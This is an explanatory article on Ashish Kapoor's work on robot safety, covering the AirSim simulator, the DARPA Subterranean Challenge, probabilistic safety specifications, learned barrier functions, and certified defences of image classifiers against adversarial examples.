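# Ashish Kapoor on making robots and autonomous systems safe

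## AirSim and the case for testing robots in simulation

Ashish Kapoor is a machine learning researcher who led Microsoft's work on autonomous systems, which are machines, such as drones and self-driving cars, that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. He created AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars that Microsoft released in February 2017. According to a 2026 profile in GeekWire, a technology news site, he spent 17 years at Microsoft and finished as general manager of its autonomous systems and robotics research group. In 2023 he and two members of that team, Sai Vemprala and Shuhang Chen, founded Scaled Foundations, which has since become General Robotics. Kapoor is chief executive of the company, which sells software for deploying robots in places like factories and warehouses.

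Kapoor is also a pilot. He grew up in India, where he saw few openings in aviation, took a doctorate in machine learning in the United States, and got his private pilot's licence in 2009. Later he built an aeroplane, designed its avionics to run machine learning software, and made the first test flight himself. He told a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that the flight was probably "the scariest thing that I ever did". He said that taking the aircraft through certification and flight testing taught him what a robust system requires. He compared AI in 2018 with aviation a century earlier, which was dangerous until people developed protocols and processes that made it safe.

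Kapoor has discussed robot safety in interviews, conference talks, Microsoft blog posts and technical papers, which deserve different weights. In interviews he speaks for himself, but loosely. The papers contain measurements, but they have several authors, so an argument in one of them is not necessarily his. Company announcements are partly marketing, and some of the boldest claims for simulation come from them or from his Microsoft colleague Gurdeep Pall, not from Kapoor.

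### What a robot has to get right

The software of an autonomous system does three jobs. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the world, planning uses that description to choose what to do, and control converts the choice into motor commands. On a later Microsoft Research podcast (2019), Kapoor used drone racing as his example. A human racer watches video from the drone's camera and sends back four numbers: thrust, yaw, roll and pitch. Software that replaces the racer has to get from the image to those numbers many times a second, and an error in one step affects the steps after it. If perception puts a wall two metres too far away, even a flawless planner can fly the drone into it.

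Engineers who develop such software in a simulator face the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. A related problem is natural shift, which is an ordinary change in conditions that the training data did not cover, such as fog or a new camera angle. A robot trained only in simulation encounters this kind of shift whenever it operates in the real world.

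Simulation lets developers run very large numbers of tests at low cost. Passing these tests shows that a system behaved correctly in the cases tried. It does not provide a certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system behaves correctly for every input or condition in a stated set.

### How AirSim works

Kapoor likes to call AirSim a "video game on steroids" that software plays instead of a person. The description is fairly literal, since AirSim is a plugin for Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017), in *AirSim*, the paper that introduced the simulator and lists Kapoor as its fourth author, describe a loop. AirSim sends made-up sensor readings to the flight controller, the low-level software that keeps a drone stable. The controller replies with motor signals, and a model of the vehicle turns these into forces. For each propeller the thrust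 is

$$F_i = C_T \, \rho \, \omega_{max}^2 \, D^4 \, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the control signal, $\rho$ the density of the air, $D$ the propeller's diameter, $\omega_{max}$ its top speed and $C_T$ a coefficient that depends on its shape. A physics engine adds drag and gravity, works out the acceleration and moves the drone forward by one small step. It can do this about 1,000 times a second. The new position determines the next set of sensor readings, and the loop starts again.

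The simulated sensors are deliberately imperfect. A gyroscope, for instance, returns the true rate of rotation plus random noise and a bias that drifts over time, with the size of each taken from the manufacturer's data sheet. GPS readings arrive about 200 milliseconds late. Unreal draws the camera images, and because the engine tracks which object occupies each pixel and how far away it is, every image can come with perfect labels. By 2018 Kapoor could also offer rain, snow and a choice of time of day. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones that use language models, also lists lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, among the sensors.

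Older simulators had some of this. Gazebo, the most popular, handled a wider range of robots, but Shah and colleagues judged that it had fallen behind on visual realism, which matters for any robot that steers by camera. They also designed AirSim's programming interface so that the drone's higher-level software runs unchanged on a simulated vehicle or a real one. This is probably the most useful feature for safety testing, because the program being tested is the one that will later fly the real drone.

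### Two arguments for simulation

Kapoor made two arguments on the 2018 podcast, one of them about data. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, had mastered arcade games such as Pac-Man, but only after hundreds of millions of frames of play. Kapoor estimated that 100 million frames at 30 frames a second would take "more than a month", and it works out to about 39 days of continuous running. A real drone cannot run continuously. *Resilient and Modular Subterranean Exploration* (Scherer, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone, built for an underground robot contest, that flew for 13 minutes on a battery. It would need about 4,300 flights to collect 39 days of data, and many of them would end in a crash while the software was still learning. A simulator can run many copies at once, and a simulated crash wastes only computing time.

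Kapoor's other argument for simulation was that it lets developers "make the mistakes in the safety of our labs" and remove the bugs before anything takes off. He thought this especially important for drones, which anyone can buy and which fly low, near people and buildings. Piavis, Kapoor and Shah (2018) connected the two arguments in *Tech Showcase*, a session at a Microsoft summit for academics. They said that systems that learn from data can fail in ways that jeopardise safety, and that near-realistic simulation could reduce both the shortage of data and the risk.

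A simulator might easily be good enough for training a robot but not for testing its safety. Training images only have to improve the robot's perception, which a developer can check against real images. A safety test has to reproduce the conditions that will cause failures, including those nobody has thought of.

The best evidence Kapoor has offered for the data argument comes from a project to spot poachers at night from drones with thermal cameras. In the September 2019 Microsoft blog post *Helping first responders achieve more with autonomous systems and AirSim*, he wrote that labelling 39,380 frames of real footage had taken about 800 hours over six months, yet the detector trained on them was not accurate enough. Simulated flights over a virtual savanna then raised its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, by 35.2%. He gave no matching figure for recall, the share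 of poachers and animals it finds, and a detector can gain precision by reporting fewer detections. Still, the project provides a before-and-after comparison, which most claims for simulation lack.

### Simulated flight against real flight

Shah and colleagues tested AirSim's realism by flying a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) around a square with 5-metre sides and a circle with a 10-metre radius, then sending the same commands to a real one. They compared the tracks using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either track to the nearest point on the other. It was 0.65 metres for the square and 1.47 metres for the circle. They called the tracks "fairly close" and attributed the difference to factors such as light wind and approximations in the vehicle model. That description seems fair for open air, but in a mine passage or next to a wind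 turbine, an error of a metre and a half could cause a collision.

The sensor results were more uneven. The simulated barometer and magnetometer behaved much like the real ones. The accelerometer also matched well while the drone sat on the ground, with a variance of 0.000178 m²/s⁴ in simulation and 0.000193 in reality. In flight, however, the variance was 0.00175 in simulation and 9.46 in reality, about 5,400 times larger. The real readings therefore had a standard deviation of about 3 m/s², nearly a third of the acceleration due to gravity, compared with 0.04 m/s² in simulation. The difference probably arose because AirSim did not model how running motors shake the airframe.

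This error illustrates the gap between simulation and reality. It did not show up in the stationary test but was very large in flight, and the team found it only by flying a real drone. Software that relied too heavily on its accelerometer could have passed every simulated test. Shah and colleagues also listed effects they had not yet modelled, including detailed collisions, most camera defects, the loss of GPS signal behind obstacles and complex wind. All this applies to the 2017 version, which was compared with one drone flying two simple patterns. Later versions added a good deal.

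### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

AirSim's most public trial was the Subterranean Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up to develop robots that could search tunnels, city undergrounds and caves after a disaster. In the first scored event, in August 2019, eleven teams sent robots into two courses in Pittsburgh mines to look for objects such as backpacks and mock survivors. According to DARPA's *Rolling, Walking, Flying, and Floating, SubT Challenge Teams Traverse the Tunnel Circuit* (2019), each course held 20 objects, and a team scored by identifying an object and locating it to within five metres. Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon University and Oregon State University, won with 25 points, and the runner-up scored 11.

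Microsoft had announced its partnership with Explorer that April in Microsoft Research's *rapidly enabling autonomy at scale with simulation*. Kapoor's blog post describes the two kilometres of virtual tunnels that the partnership built. Artists assembled the tunnels from reference material on real mines, and the team could fill them with smoke, dust or vapour. (On the podcast that November, the length was given as "several miles".) The simulated lidar used the same settings as the one on the robots. Kapoor described the benefit modestly, saying that the simulation helped the team validate its methods and collect training data for perception.

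Pall, who ran Microsoft's business AI division, made a much stronger claim on the same podcast. Microsoft's thesis was that robot "brains" made in simulation would perform far better in the real world than anything else, and he said that with the win "this got completely established".

Team Explorer's win does not show whether the simulator helped, because no version of the team competed without having used it, and the team differed from its rivals in many other ways. Sebastian Scherer, its co-leader, told Spice (2019), in *Carnegie Mellon Robotics Team Wins Initial DARPA Event*, that "Mobility was a big advantage for us." Most teams had bought their robots, but Explorer had designed its own, with big wheels and powerful motors, and had put them through what Scherer called "brutal" testing in a real mine. Spice's article does not mention simulation.

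The team's technical paper further weakens Pall's account. Scherer and colleagues write that they trained their object detectors on images they had collected by hand or recorded during practice runs. AirSim images first appear in their account of the next event, the Urban Circuit of February 2020. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's *How autonomous systems use AI that learns from the world around it*, which says the team won the first event using AirSim to train its robots to recognise objects. The paper may leave something out, but the engineers' own description of their training data is the better source on this point. They also caution that it is difficult to attribute their success to any specific component.

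The virtual tunnels had not prepared the team for a problem it met in the mine on the first day. The long, smooth walls near the entrance had too few distinct features for the robots' mapping software to track, so the two robots' maps diverged. The team recalled both robots, had several crew members stand at the gate as landmarks, and started again, having lost 20 of its 60 minutes.

Explorer did use AirSim images for the Urban Circuit, but its detectors did worse than expected. On the last day, the human operator spotted every object that scored by watching the camera feeds. *Team Explorer Finishes Second In DARPA Competition* (Spice, 2020) reports that the team scored 11 points to the winner's 16. Scherer and colleagues blame the detectors' results on longer viewing distances and a lack of time to gather new real images, so neither this result nor the earlier win proves whether simulated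 data helps. Aupperlee reported for Carnegie Mellon that Explorer came fourth in the 2021 final.

The team that won the final, CERBERUS, had come sixth in the first event. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes training a detector on hand-labelled real images and using simulation only to test individual pieces of software on a single robot. The team nonetheless recommends using more simulation, because labelling by hand was slow and left them short of data. The engineers on both teams seem to agree with Kapoor that simulation is useful, but the contest results don't show how useful it is. To find out, one would train the same detector with and without simulated images and score both versions on the same footage from a real mine.

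### Project AirSim and the problem of certification

In July 2022 Microsoft announced Project AirSim, a commercial platform for building and testing autonomous aircraft on its Azure cloud service, and said it was retiring the open-source AirSim. The original had required a lot of skill in coding and machine learning, while the new product came with ready-made environments and pretrained models for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and landing precisely. The aircraft maker Bell, an early customer, used it to practise landing drones on pads hidden by snow, leaves or standing water.

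Pall also saw a role for it in regulation. Microsoft planned to work with civil aviation authorities on scenarios that an autonomous aircraft would have to fly through in simulation, such as blinding rain, strong wind or a lost GPS signal. Pall said that completing the flight every time could be an important step toward certification. In the announcement, Kapoor discussed data and the growth of aviation, but he had written in 2019 that simulation was a foundation for testing systems that "eventually would be provably robust and certified".

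How much would a perfect record in such scenarios show? Suppose an aircraft has a fixed probability $p$ of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 clean runs, the largest $p$ that still gives at least a 5% chance of such a record is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

A thousand clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or one flight in 330. That bound is far too weak for an aircraft that flies over people. Kapoor's case for simulation is strongest here, because showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, which is feasible in a simulator but out of the question for most real test programmes.

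The bound covers only the conditions that the simulator generates. If 1% of real flights met something it leaves out, like the vibration missing from AirSim in 2017, and the aircraft failed on half of those, the failure rate would rise by 0.5 percentage points. That is more than the 0.3% bound, and more simulated runs would not reveal it. Nor do a thousand flights through nearly the same rainstorm count as a thousand independent trials. Failures are more informative than passes, since a crash in the simulator gives an engineer something to check on the real machine. Kapoor's 2019 post mentions work on "falsification", which means searching deliberately for conditions that make a system fail. This is arguably a better use of a simulator than adding more clean runs.

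More varied test worlds would help with repetition. *SubTGraph* (2026), which presents a way to generate synthetic underground environments, notes that the DARPA challenge released no simulated worlds for statistical validation. It also reports that entrants in the challenge's separate virtual competition got competitive results on the real sets after testing mainly on worlds built from standard tiles, which gives some grounds for optimism about transfer. Even with varied worlds, measuring how often a robot that passes in simulation will also pass underground takes matched trials, in which the same robot attempts the same tasks in both places. Shah and colleagues ran trials of this kind on a small scale with their square and circle.

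## Planning safely when perception can fail

Simulation can reveal many, but not all, of a robot's perception errors before deployment. On the Microsoft Research podcast in 2018, Kapoor said that a robot's perception is "never going to be foolproof", because the world will always contain variables that the robot's designers have not modelled. The robot therefore needs a way to stay safe when its perception is wrong. Kapoor proposed building machine learning systems that can detect when they are likely to make a mistake. A drone with such a system could fly fast when it had a clear view and slow down in rain or haze. It would also simulate plausible outcomes before each decision, then choose between an aggressive move and a cautious one.

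Kapoor had already helped work out a mathematical version of this idea. *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2016) introduced a language for safety rules that take a robot's uncertainty into account. Dorsa Sadigh, of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work while at Microsoft Research.

### Safety rules that include probabilities

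In this method, a person writes a safety specification, a precise statement of the conditions the system must always satisfy. A learned model supplies a probability distribution over whatever is uncertain, such as the position of a ceiling. An optimiser then searches for the plan that best meets a given objective while satisfying the specification with at least a chosen probability.

The specification uses an extension of signal temporal logic, an existing language whose basic statements are inequalities about the robot's state, such as "the height is below two metres". Operators like "and", "or", "globally" (at every moment in an interval), "eventually" and "until" combine these into longer rules. The original language assumes that the robot knows the quantities in its rules exactly. Sadigh and Kapoor replaced each basic inequality with a statement about probability:

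$$P(\lambda_\alpha(x) < 0) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $\alpha$ is the uncertain quantity, $\lambda_\alpha(x)$ is negative when the robot is safe, and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk.

That probability is usually hard to compute. It becomes easy if $\alpha$ follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_\alpha(x)$ is the weighted sum $\alpha^\top x$. The condition is then

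$$\mu^\top x - \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\,\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} x \rVert < 0$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. For any risk below 50%, $\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is negative, so the second term adds a safety margin. The margin grows as the model becomes less certain or the person accepts less risk.

This constraint is convex, so an optimiser can solve it efficiently. Rules that use only "and" and "globally" stay convex, while "or", "eventually" and "until" introduce yes-or-no choices that can make the problem much harder. The robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, updates its distribution with new sensor data and plans again.

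### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a robot is heading toward an obstacle that its perception places 10 metres away, and its operator accepts a 1% risk of hitting it. Let the true distance $D$ be Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $s$ be the point where the robot stops. Setting $x = (s, 1)$ and $\alpha = (1, -D)$ makes $\alpha^\top x$ equal to $s - D$, which is negative if the robot stops short of the obstacle. The constraint becomes

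$$s < 10 + \Phi^{-1}(0.01)\,\sigma \approx 10 - 2.33\,\sigma$$

If the distance estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the robot must stop within 7.7 metres. If the standard deviation is 3 metres, it must stop within 3.0 metres, even though the estimated distance is the same. Assuming it brakes at 4 m/s² and reacts instantly, it can approach at 7.8 m/s with the smaller standard deviation but only 4.9 m/s with the larger one. The same calculation makes Kapoor's drone slow down in haze without a specific rule for haze.

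The 1% figure is accurate only if the model's error distribution is. If the model's standard deviation is 1 metre but its errors actually have a standard deviation of 3 metres, the robot stops at 7.7 metres and the risk of a collision is about 22%. If the spread is right but haze makes obstacles look 2 metres farther away than they are, the risk is about 37%. The calculation leaves out any obstacle the sensors miss entirely, such as a glass door. Sadigh and Kapoor note that other distributions can be approximated as Gaussian, but this is risky when a few errors are very large, because those errors matter most at a 1% limit.

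The limit also applies to each time step separately, so "globally" requires every step to meet the 99% threshold but doesn't require a 99% chance that the whole journey is safe. Over 20 steps, the total risk could in principle reach 20%. It would usually be lower, because an estimate that is right at one step is likely to be right at the next, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much lower.

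### What the experiments showed

Sadigh and Kapoor tried the method on three simulated problems. In one, a quadrotor had to take off and land at another spot without hitting a ceiling whose position it did not know. The specification required 95% confidence at each step. The drone's first estimate put the ceiling too high, and its first planned path met the 95% requirement but went through the real ceiling, an example of the weakness described above. New sensor readings corrected the estimate in time, and the drone landed safely.

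Another quadrotor had to fly to a point 90 centimetres up, but could rise above 10 centimetres only if there was at least 80% confidence in its battery. The quadrotor climbed to the goal when the simulation treated the charge as known. When the charge was very uncertain, it stayed low whenever confidence fell below 80%. In the last problem, a self-driving car had to turn right at a red light as another car approached. It turned first when the planner treated the other car's speed as certain, and waited when the planner allowed for some uncertainty.

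In each case the uncertainty changed the robot's behaviour in a sensible way. But the paper reports only single runs, with no collision rates, so it does not show how often the method keeps a robot safe or whether the actual risk stays below the chosen limit.

Planning was also too slow. Each round took less than 2 seconds, but the quadrotor was supposed to replan every 0.03 seconds and the car every 0.1. A real drone can't pause while the optimiser works, as a simulator can. A follow-up paper by Dey, Kapoor and Sadigh (2016) combined the logic with faster planning based on sampling and aimed to produce plans in real time.

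### Limiting risk versus planning for the worst case

On the Microsoft Research podcast in 2019, Kapoor described a different aim. Since machine learning systems make mistakes, he said, his group was working on "policies that are optimal in the worst case". A planner of this kind starts with a set $W$ of possible conditions and picks the policy $\pi$ whose worst result anywhere in that set is as good as possible:

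$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{w \in W} \; \text{cost}(\pi, w)$$

A 1% risk limit does not bound how bad the outcome can be in the 1% of cases it allows. A worst-case policy bounds the harm, but only for conditions inside $W$. In the stopping example, the Gaussian gives some probability to every distance, including zero, so a robot that planned for all of them could never move. An engineer would have to choose a range, say 7 to 13 metres. The robot would then stop before 7 metres, but it would have no guarantee of avoiding an obstacle at 6 metres.

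Sadigh and Kapoor dismissed worst-case planning as "inapplicable and too conservative" in *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015), a preprint of the 2016 paper. In the published version, they wrote only that it can be conservative. Kapoor may have changed his mind by 2019, or he may have been speaking loosely then, since he did not describe a method. Worst-case reasoning suits some problems, including the certified guarantees for image classifiers in the next section. With either approach, a person still has to choose how much risk to accept or which conditions to consider.

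### ConBaT: learning the safety check from examples

Some safety rules are hard to write down, particularly when the robot's input is hundreds of laser readings. In *ConBaT* (2023), a paper from MIT and Microsoft with Kapoor as last author, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues tried to learn such a rule from examples.

The method borrows from control theory the idea of a barrier function, a score $h$ that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot must also act so that

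$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to the uncertain quantity above). The closer the score gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If these conditions hold for every state, a robot that starts out safe stays safe.

ConBaT learns an approximation of this score. It starts with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that has learned to drive by imitating an expert. Expert driving rarely shows what to avoid, so the team also recorded drives that ended in crashes. They labelled every moment of the safe drives as safe. For the crashes, they labelled the early part as safe and only the final moment as unsafe, and left the stretch in between unlabelled because they could not be sure whether it was safe. A second network, the critic, learned from these labels to score states. During driving, the transformer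 proposes a steering angle and the critic scores the state it would lead to. If the score is too low, an optimiser searches for a small steering change that raises it.

Meng and colleagues tested ConBaT on a simulated racing car that could steer but not brake. They trained it on one track, then ran it 128 times on that track and on each of two new ones. It never crashed on the training track or the one modelled on Silverstone, but it crashed in 61.7% of runs on the one modelled on Austin. The imitation network alone crashed in every run on all three tracks, so the critic helped. But 128 runs without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate on that track is below about 2.3%, and the Austin result shows that a perfect record on two tracks does not guarantee safety on another.

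They also simulated a car with a laser scanner in a map of a real office. The critic cut its collision rate from 35.2% to 18.0%, the lowest of any method they compared, including reinforcement learning and a conventional planner. With only 106 recorded crashes to learn from, ConBaT already did better than all the alternatives.

The critic could also make the driving worse. The training includes a penalty that keeps the score from falling too fast, and the team tried ten penalty strengths. At the six weakest, the car crashed in 63% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% without the critic. The team kept the strength that did best in the same simulated office, so the 18% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

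The main drawback of learning the check is that it no longer comes with a proof of safety. The barrier theorem requires its conditions to hold in every state, but training enforces them only approximately and only in recorded states. When Meng and colleagues mapped the critic's scores across the office, they found that it had marked an unsafe area as safe. They acknowledge that ConBaT may fail on data unlike its training data or when the optimiser gets stuck on a poor correction. They also acknowledge that they tested it only in simulation.

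ConBaT did less well in a later comparison. Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, rebuilt it as a baseline for their own method and tested both on three simulated systems. ConBaT avoided collisions in 72.9% of runs with a simple point-like vehicle, 64.6% with a car and 91.7% with a small drone, while their method scored 100%, 97.9% and 94.8%. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the gap may be overstated. But Chauhan and Garg also point out that checking only the next step can let a robot drift into a position from which no safe action remains, which is a plausible cause of the gap.

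A learned check is also harder to inspect. Anyone can read "stay one metre from the wall" and object to it, whereas ConBaT's rule is spread across the weights of a network. But the rule is easy to replace. When the team labelled driving in a straight line as unsafe and trained a new critic, without changing the network that drove the car, the car began to weave down straight corridors.

### Who is responsible for a failure

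Kapoor's view of responsibility depends on a written specification. On the 2019 podcast he said that a human designer gives the system its safety specifications, and if the system fails because of something they don't cover, the designer is at fault for not having thought of it. His group's rule was that each mistake should be traceable to "a responsible human who can then take corrective action". For the same reason, he preferred "automated decision-making" to "autonomous" when he discussed air traffic control.

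This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2018. If the world will always contain things that designers have not modelled, some failures will fall outside any specification a competent person could have written, and it seems unfair to blame the designer for them. The principle works better as a rule that somebody must be in charge of amending the specification after a failure, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Kapoor's phrase about corrective action fits this reading.

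Responsibility is harder to assign when several people share the work. Suppose the robot in the stopping example halts at 7.7 metres and still hits the obstacle. The perception team may have understated the uncertainty, in which case the specification was fine. Or the distribution may have been correct and this was the 1% case, so everyone did their job and whoever accepted that risk is responsible. To find out which, investigators would need records of many distance estimates alongside the true distances, not just one crash. With ConBaT, responsibility is spread among the people who recorded the drives, labelled them and set the training penalty, and none of them wrote a specification. That is a good reason to prefer written rules where they are feasible, even if a learned check performs better on average.

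Responsibility can remain unclear even when a particular person made the mistake. *Plug-and-Play AI*, a blog post by Hernández Dalas (2026), describes a Waymo robotaxi in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a request for help. A remote operator wrongly cleared it to pass. The operator was a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a system's decisions or must approve them. The account is second-hand, and federal investigators have opened an inquiry. If it is accurate, Kapoor's principle points directly to the operator, but the corrective action might have to come from whoever trained the operator, designed the screen or decided that one person's approval was enough.

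### Regulation and the example of aviation

Kapoor uses aviation as his model for making AI safe. In 2019 he said that aircraft designers had solved a very difficult problem, so people now board planes without worrying, and that robotics should learn from the technologies they used. In 2018 he noted that autopilots already fly most of an airliner's route, with pilots in the cockpit to check that everything is set up correctly.

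Kapoor was less sure about regulation. In 2018 he attributed much of the fear of AI to a lack of understanding and wanted researchers to educate lawmakers. He expected regulation to lag behind the technology and worried that "a knee-jerk reaction to certain situations" could then stifle innovation. In 2019 he was more concerned about the lag itself. He said that plans for autonomous systems were on the web and that anyone with some engineering skill could build one quickly. He expected responsible developers to follow the rules and many bad actors to ignore them, and called this "a tension that I don't know how to resolve".

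The two worries are connected, because an accident that happens before the rules catch up is the sort of event that leads to hasty regulation. Aviation is only partly reassuring here. Many of its rules were reactions to particular crashes, though they generally followed long technical investigations. It also had advantages that robotics lacks, since airlines employ licensed pilots and fly from controlled airports, while anybody can buy a drone.

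Kapoor's proposal for crowded skies has the same difficulty. He imagined vehicles that broadcast their position and intentions, with software on each one steering clear of the others, much as hundreds of pedestrians cross at Tokyo's Shibuya intersection without colliding. This works if every vehicle takes part, but if someone flies a home-built drone that broadcasts nothing, the other vehicles have to rely on their own sensors to detect it.

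## Making robot vision robust to attacks and to ordinary changes

A cautious planner keeps a robot safer when its perception is wrong but also slows the robot down, so better perception is still useful. In 2020 and 2021, Kapoor and colleagues at Microsoft, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote three papers on the reliability of image recognition. The papers address deliberate attacks and natural changes such as fog or an unusual viewing angle.

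Kapoor mentioned both problems on Microsoft Research's podcast in 2019, before any of the papers appeared. He said that safety concerned the underlying technology as well as hackers. The papers' teams made the detailed arguments. Hadi Salman, then a research engineer at Microsoft, was the first author of two of the papers and wrote the company's blog posts about them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Microsoft's 2021 blog post *Denoised smoothing* uses a photograph of an elephant in a grassy field as an example. An attacker changes a few pixels, and the classifier (a model that assigns a label to an image) gives the wrong answer, although a person sees no difference.

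Attackers find these changes with the same mathematics that developers use for training. In training, a developer adjusts the weights of a classifier $f$ to reduce its loss $L$, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image $x$ to increase the loss:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

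Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker is willing to make, usually ones too small to see. The attacker works out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, nudges them all a little, and repeats.

Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them with stronger attacks. A certified guarantee is appealing because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

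### Denoised smoothing

Most certified defences required developers to train a special classifier from scratch. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, wanted a guarantee for classifiers that already existed. They built on a technique called randomized smoothing and added a denoiser, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each.
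2. Clean each copy with the denoiser.
3. Classify every cleaned copy.
4. Return the most common answer.

The vote makes a proof possible. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies around it also shifts slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The share of copies that get each label therefore can't change much. Suppose a noisy copy gets the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than the certified radius

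$$R = \frac{\sigma\,(z_A - z_B)}{2}$$

can alter the result. Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the values that $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse normal function from Sadigh and Kapoor's flight plans, gives for $p_A$ and $p_B$. To measure the size of a change, one squares the change in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a large neural network, so the team estimated them from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and used cautious bounds that hold with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical. It also covers only whether the label stays the same, so an incorrect label can still be certified.

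Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes $p_A$ low and the radius small or zero. The denoiser fixes much of this. Earlier defences also cleaned up images before classifying them, but they tried to remove the attacker's changes, and stronger attacks got past them. This denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added. If it removes that noise poorly, the radius shrinks, but the proof still holds.

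The denoisers that did best in the ImageNet tests were trained in two stages. The team first trained a denoiser to reproduce the clean image, then trained it further so that the classifier would give the cleaned copy the same label as the original. The second stage improved the certificates, although it left strange artefacts in the pictures. When the team treated the classifier as a black box, whose internal workings they could not use, they trained the denoiser with a different classifier instead.

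They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a standard network called ResNet-50. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, black-box classifier | Denoiser, known classifier | Classifier retrained on noisy images |
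|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

The denoiser helps a great deal, and scores are only about two percentage points lower when the classifier's workings are hidden. Retraining the classifier still works better, especially at larger radii. Larger radii also require more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With a known classifier, the system that scored 33% at a radius of 0.5 labelled 60% of unaltered images correctly, while the one that scored 14% at a radius of 1.0 labelled 38% correctly.

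Salman and colleagues also applied the method to image recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models. On all four services, they could certify more images with a denoiser than with smoothing alone. This small demonstration used 100 photographs and, to save money, only 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence at $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 0.38, even if all 100 get the same label, compared with 0.80 for 10,000 copies. A drone that checked 30 frames a second with 100 copies per frame would have to run its classifier 3,000 times a second.

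### What a certified radius covers

Suppose the noise level is 0.25, and the top two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The radius is

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount $c$, the size of the change is $c\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388c$. The certificate therefore covers values of $c$ up to 0.00083, which is about a fifth of one grey level on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

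The attacker can instead concentrate the change on a single number, altering it by up to 82 levels. But if one faulty pixel in the camera turns from black to white, the change has size $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is larger than every radius in the table.

Natural shifts are far larger than the certified radius. Brightening the whole image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of 1.52, nearly five times the radius. Thin fog that moves every value by a tenth of the full range is a change of about 39, or 120 times the radius. A new viewpoint moves the edges of objects across the image, so many pixels change completely even though the objects are the same.

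The classifier may still handle all of these correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Adding more noise would not extend the guarantee far enough. To reach a radius of 39 with the same probabilities, $\sigma$ would have to be about 30, and no denoiser could recover a picture from noise 30 times larger than the full range of brightness. A guarantee against fog would need a different set of permitted changes, based on how fog alters an image.

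### Designing objects that models recognise easily

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, a paper with Kapoor as last author, took the opposite approach and changed the object. They pointed out that engineers often control the things a robot has to recognise. A drone operator can repaint a landing pad, for example. Bright yellow seems a sensible choice, but that is a guess based on human eyesight, and neural networks tend to rely on different features. The team used an optimiser to choose the pattern:

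$$\delta_{unadv} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

This is the attacker's formula with "max" replaced by "min". Since nobody controls every pixel a camera records, the team changed only a patch stuck on the object or the texture of its surface.

To make a patch, the optimiser starts with random colours and pastes them onto a training image of the right kind of object, at a random position, size and angle. It calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, adjusts the patch but not the network to lower the loss, and moves on to another image. For a texture, a graphics program draws the object in random poses against random backgrounds. Attackers had already used similar techniques to design stickers that cause misclassification and glasses frames that fool face recognition.

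A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs by an average of 31.7 percentage points. The test used 15 kinds of corruption, none of which the team had designed the patches to handle.

That is a large gain, but the network may have been recognising the patch rather than the object. Each class had its own patch, so a "tiger" patch works rather like a label, though one that people can't read. This hardly matters for a landing pad, since the drone just has to find it, but the result shows little about how well the network recognises unmarked objects. It also suggests a security problem, because someone who copied the pattern could probably make a decoy pad.

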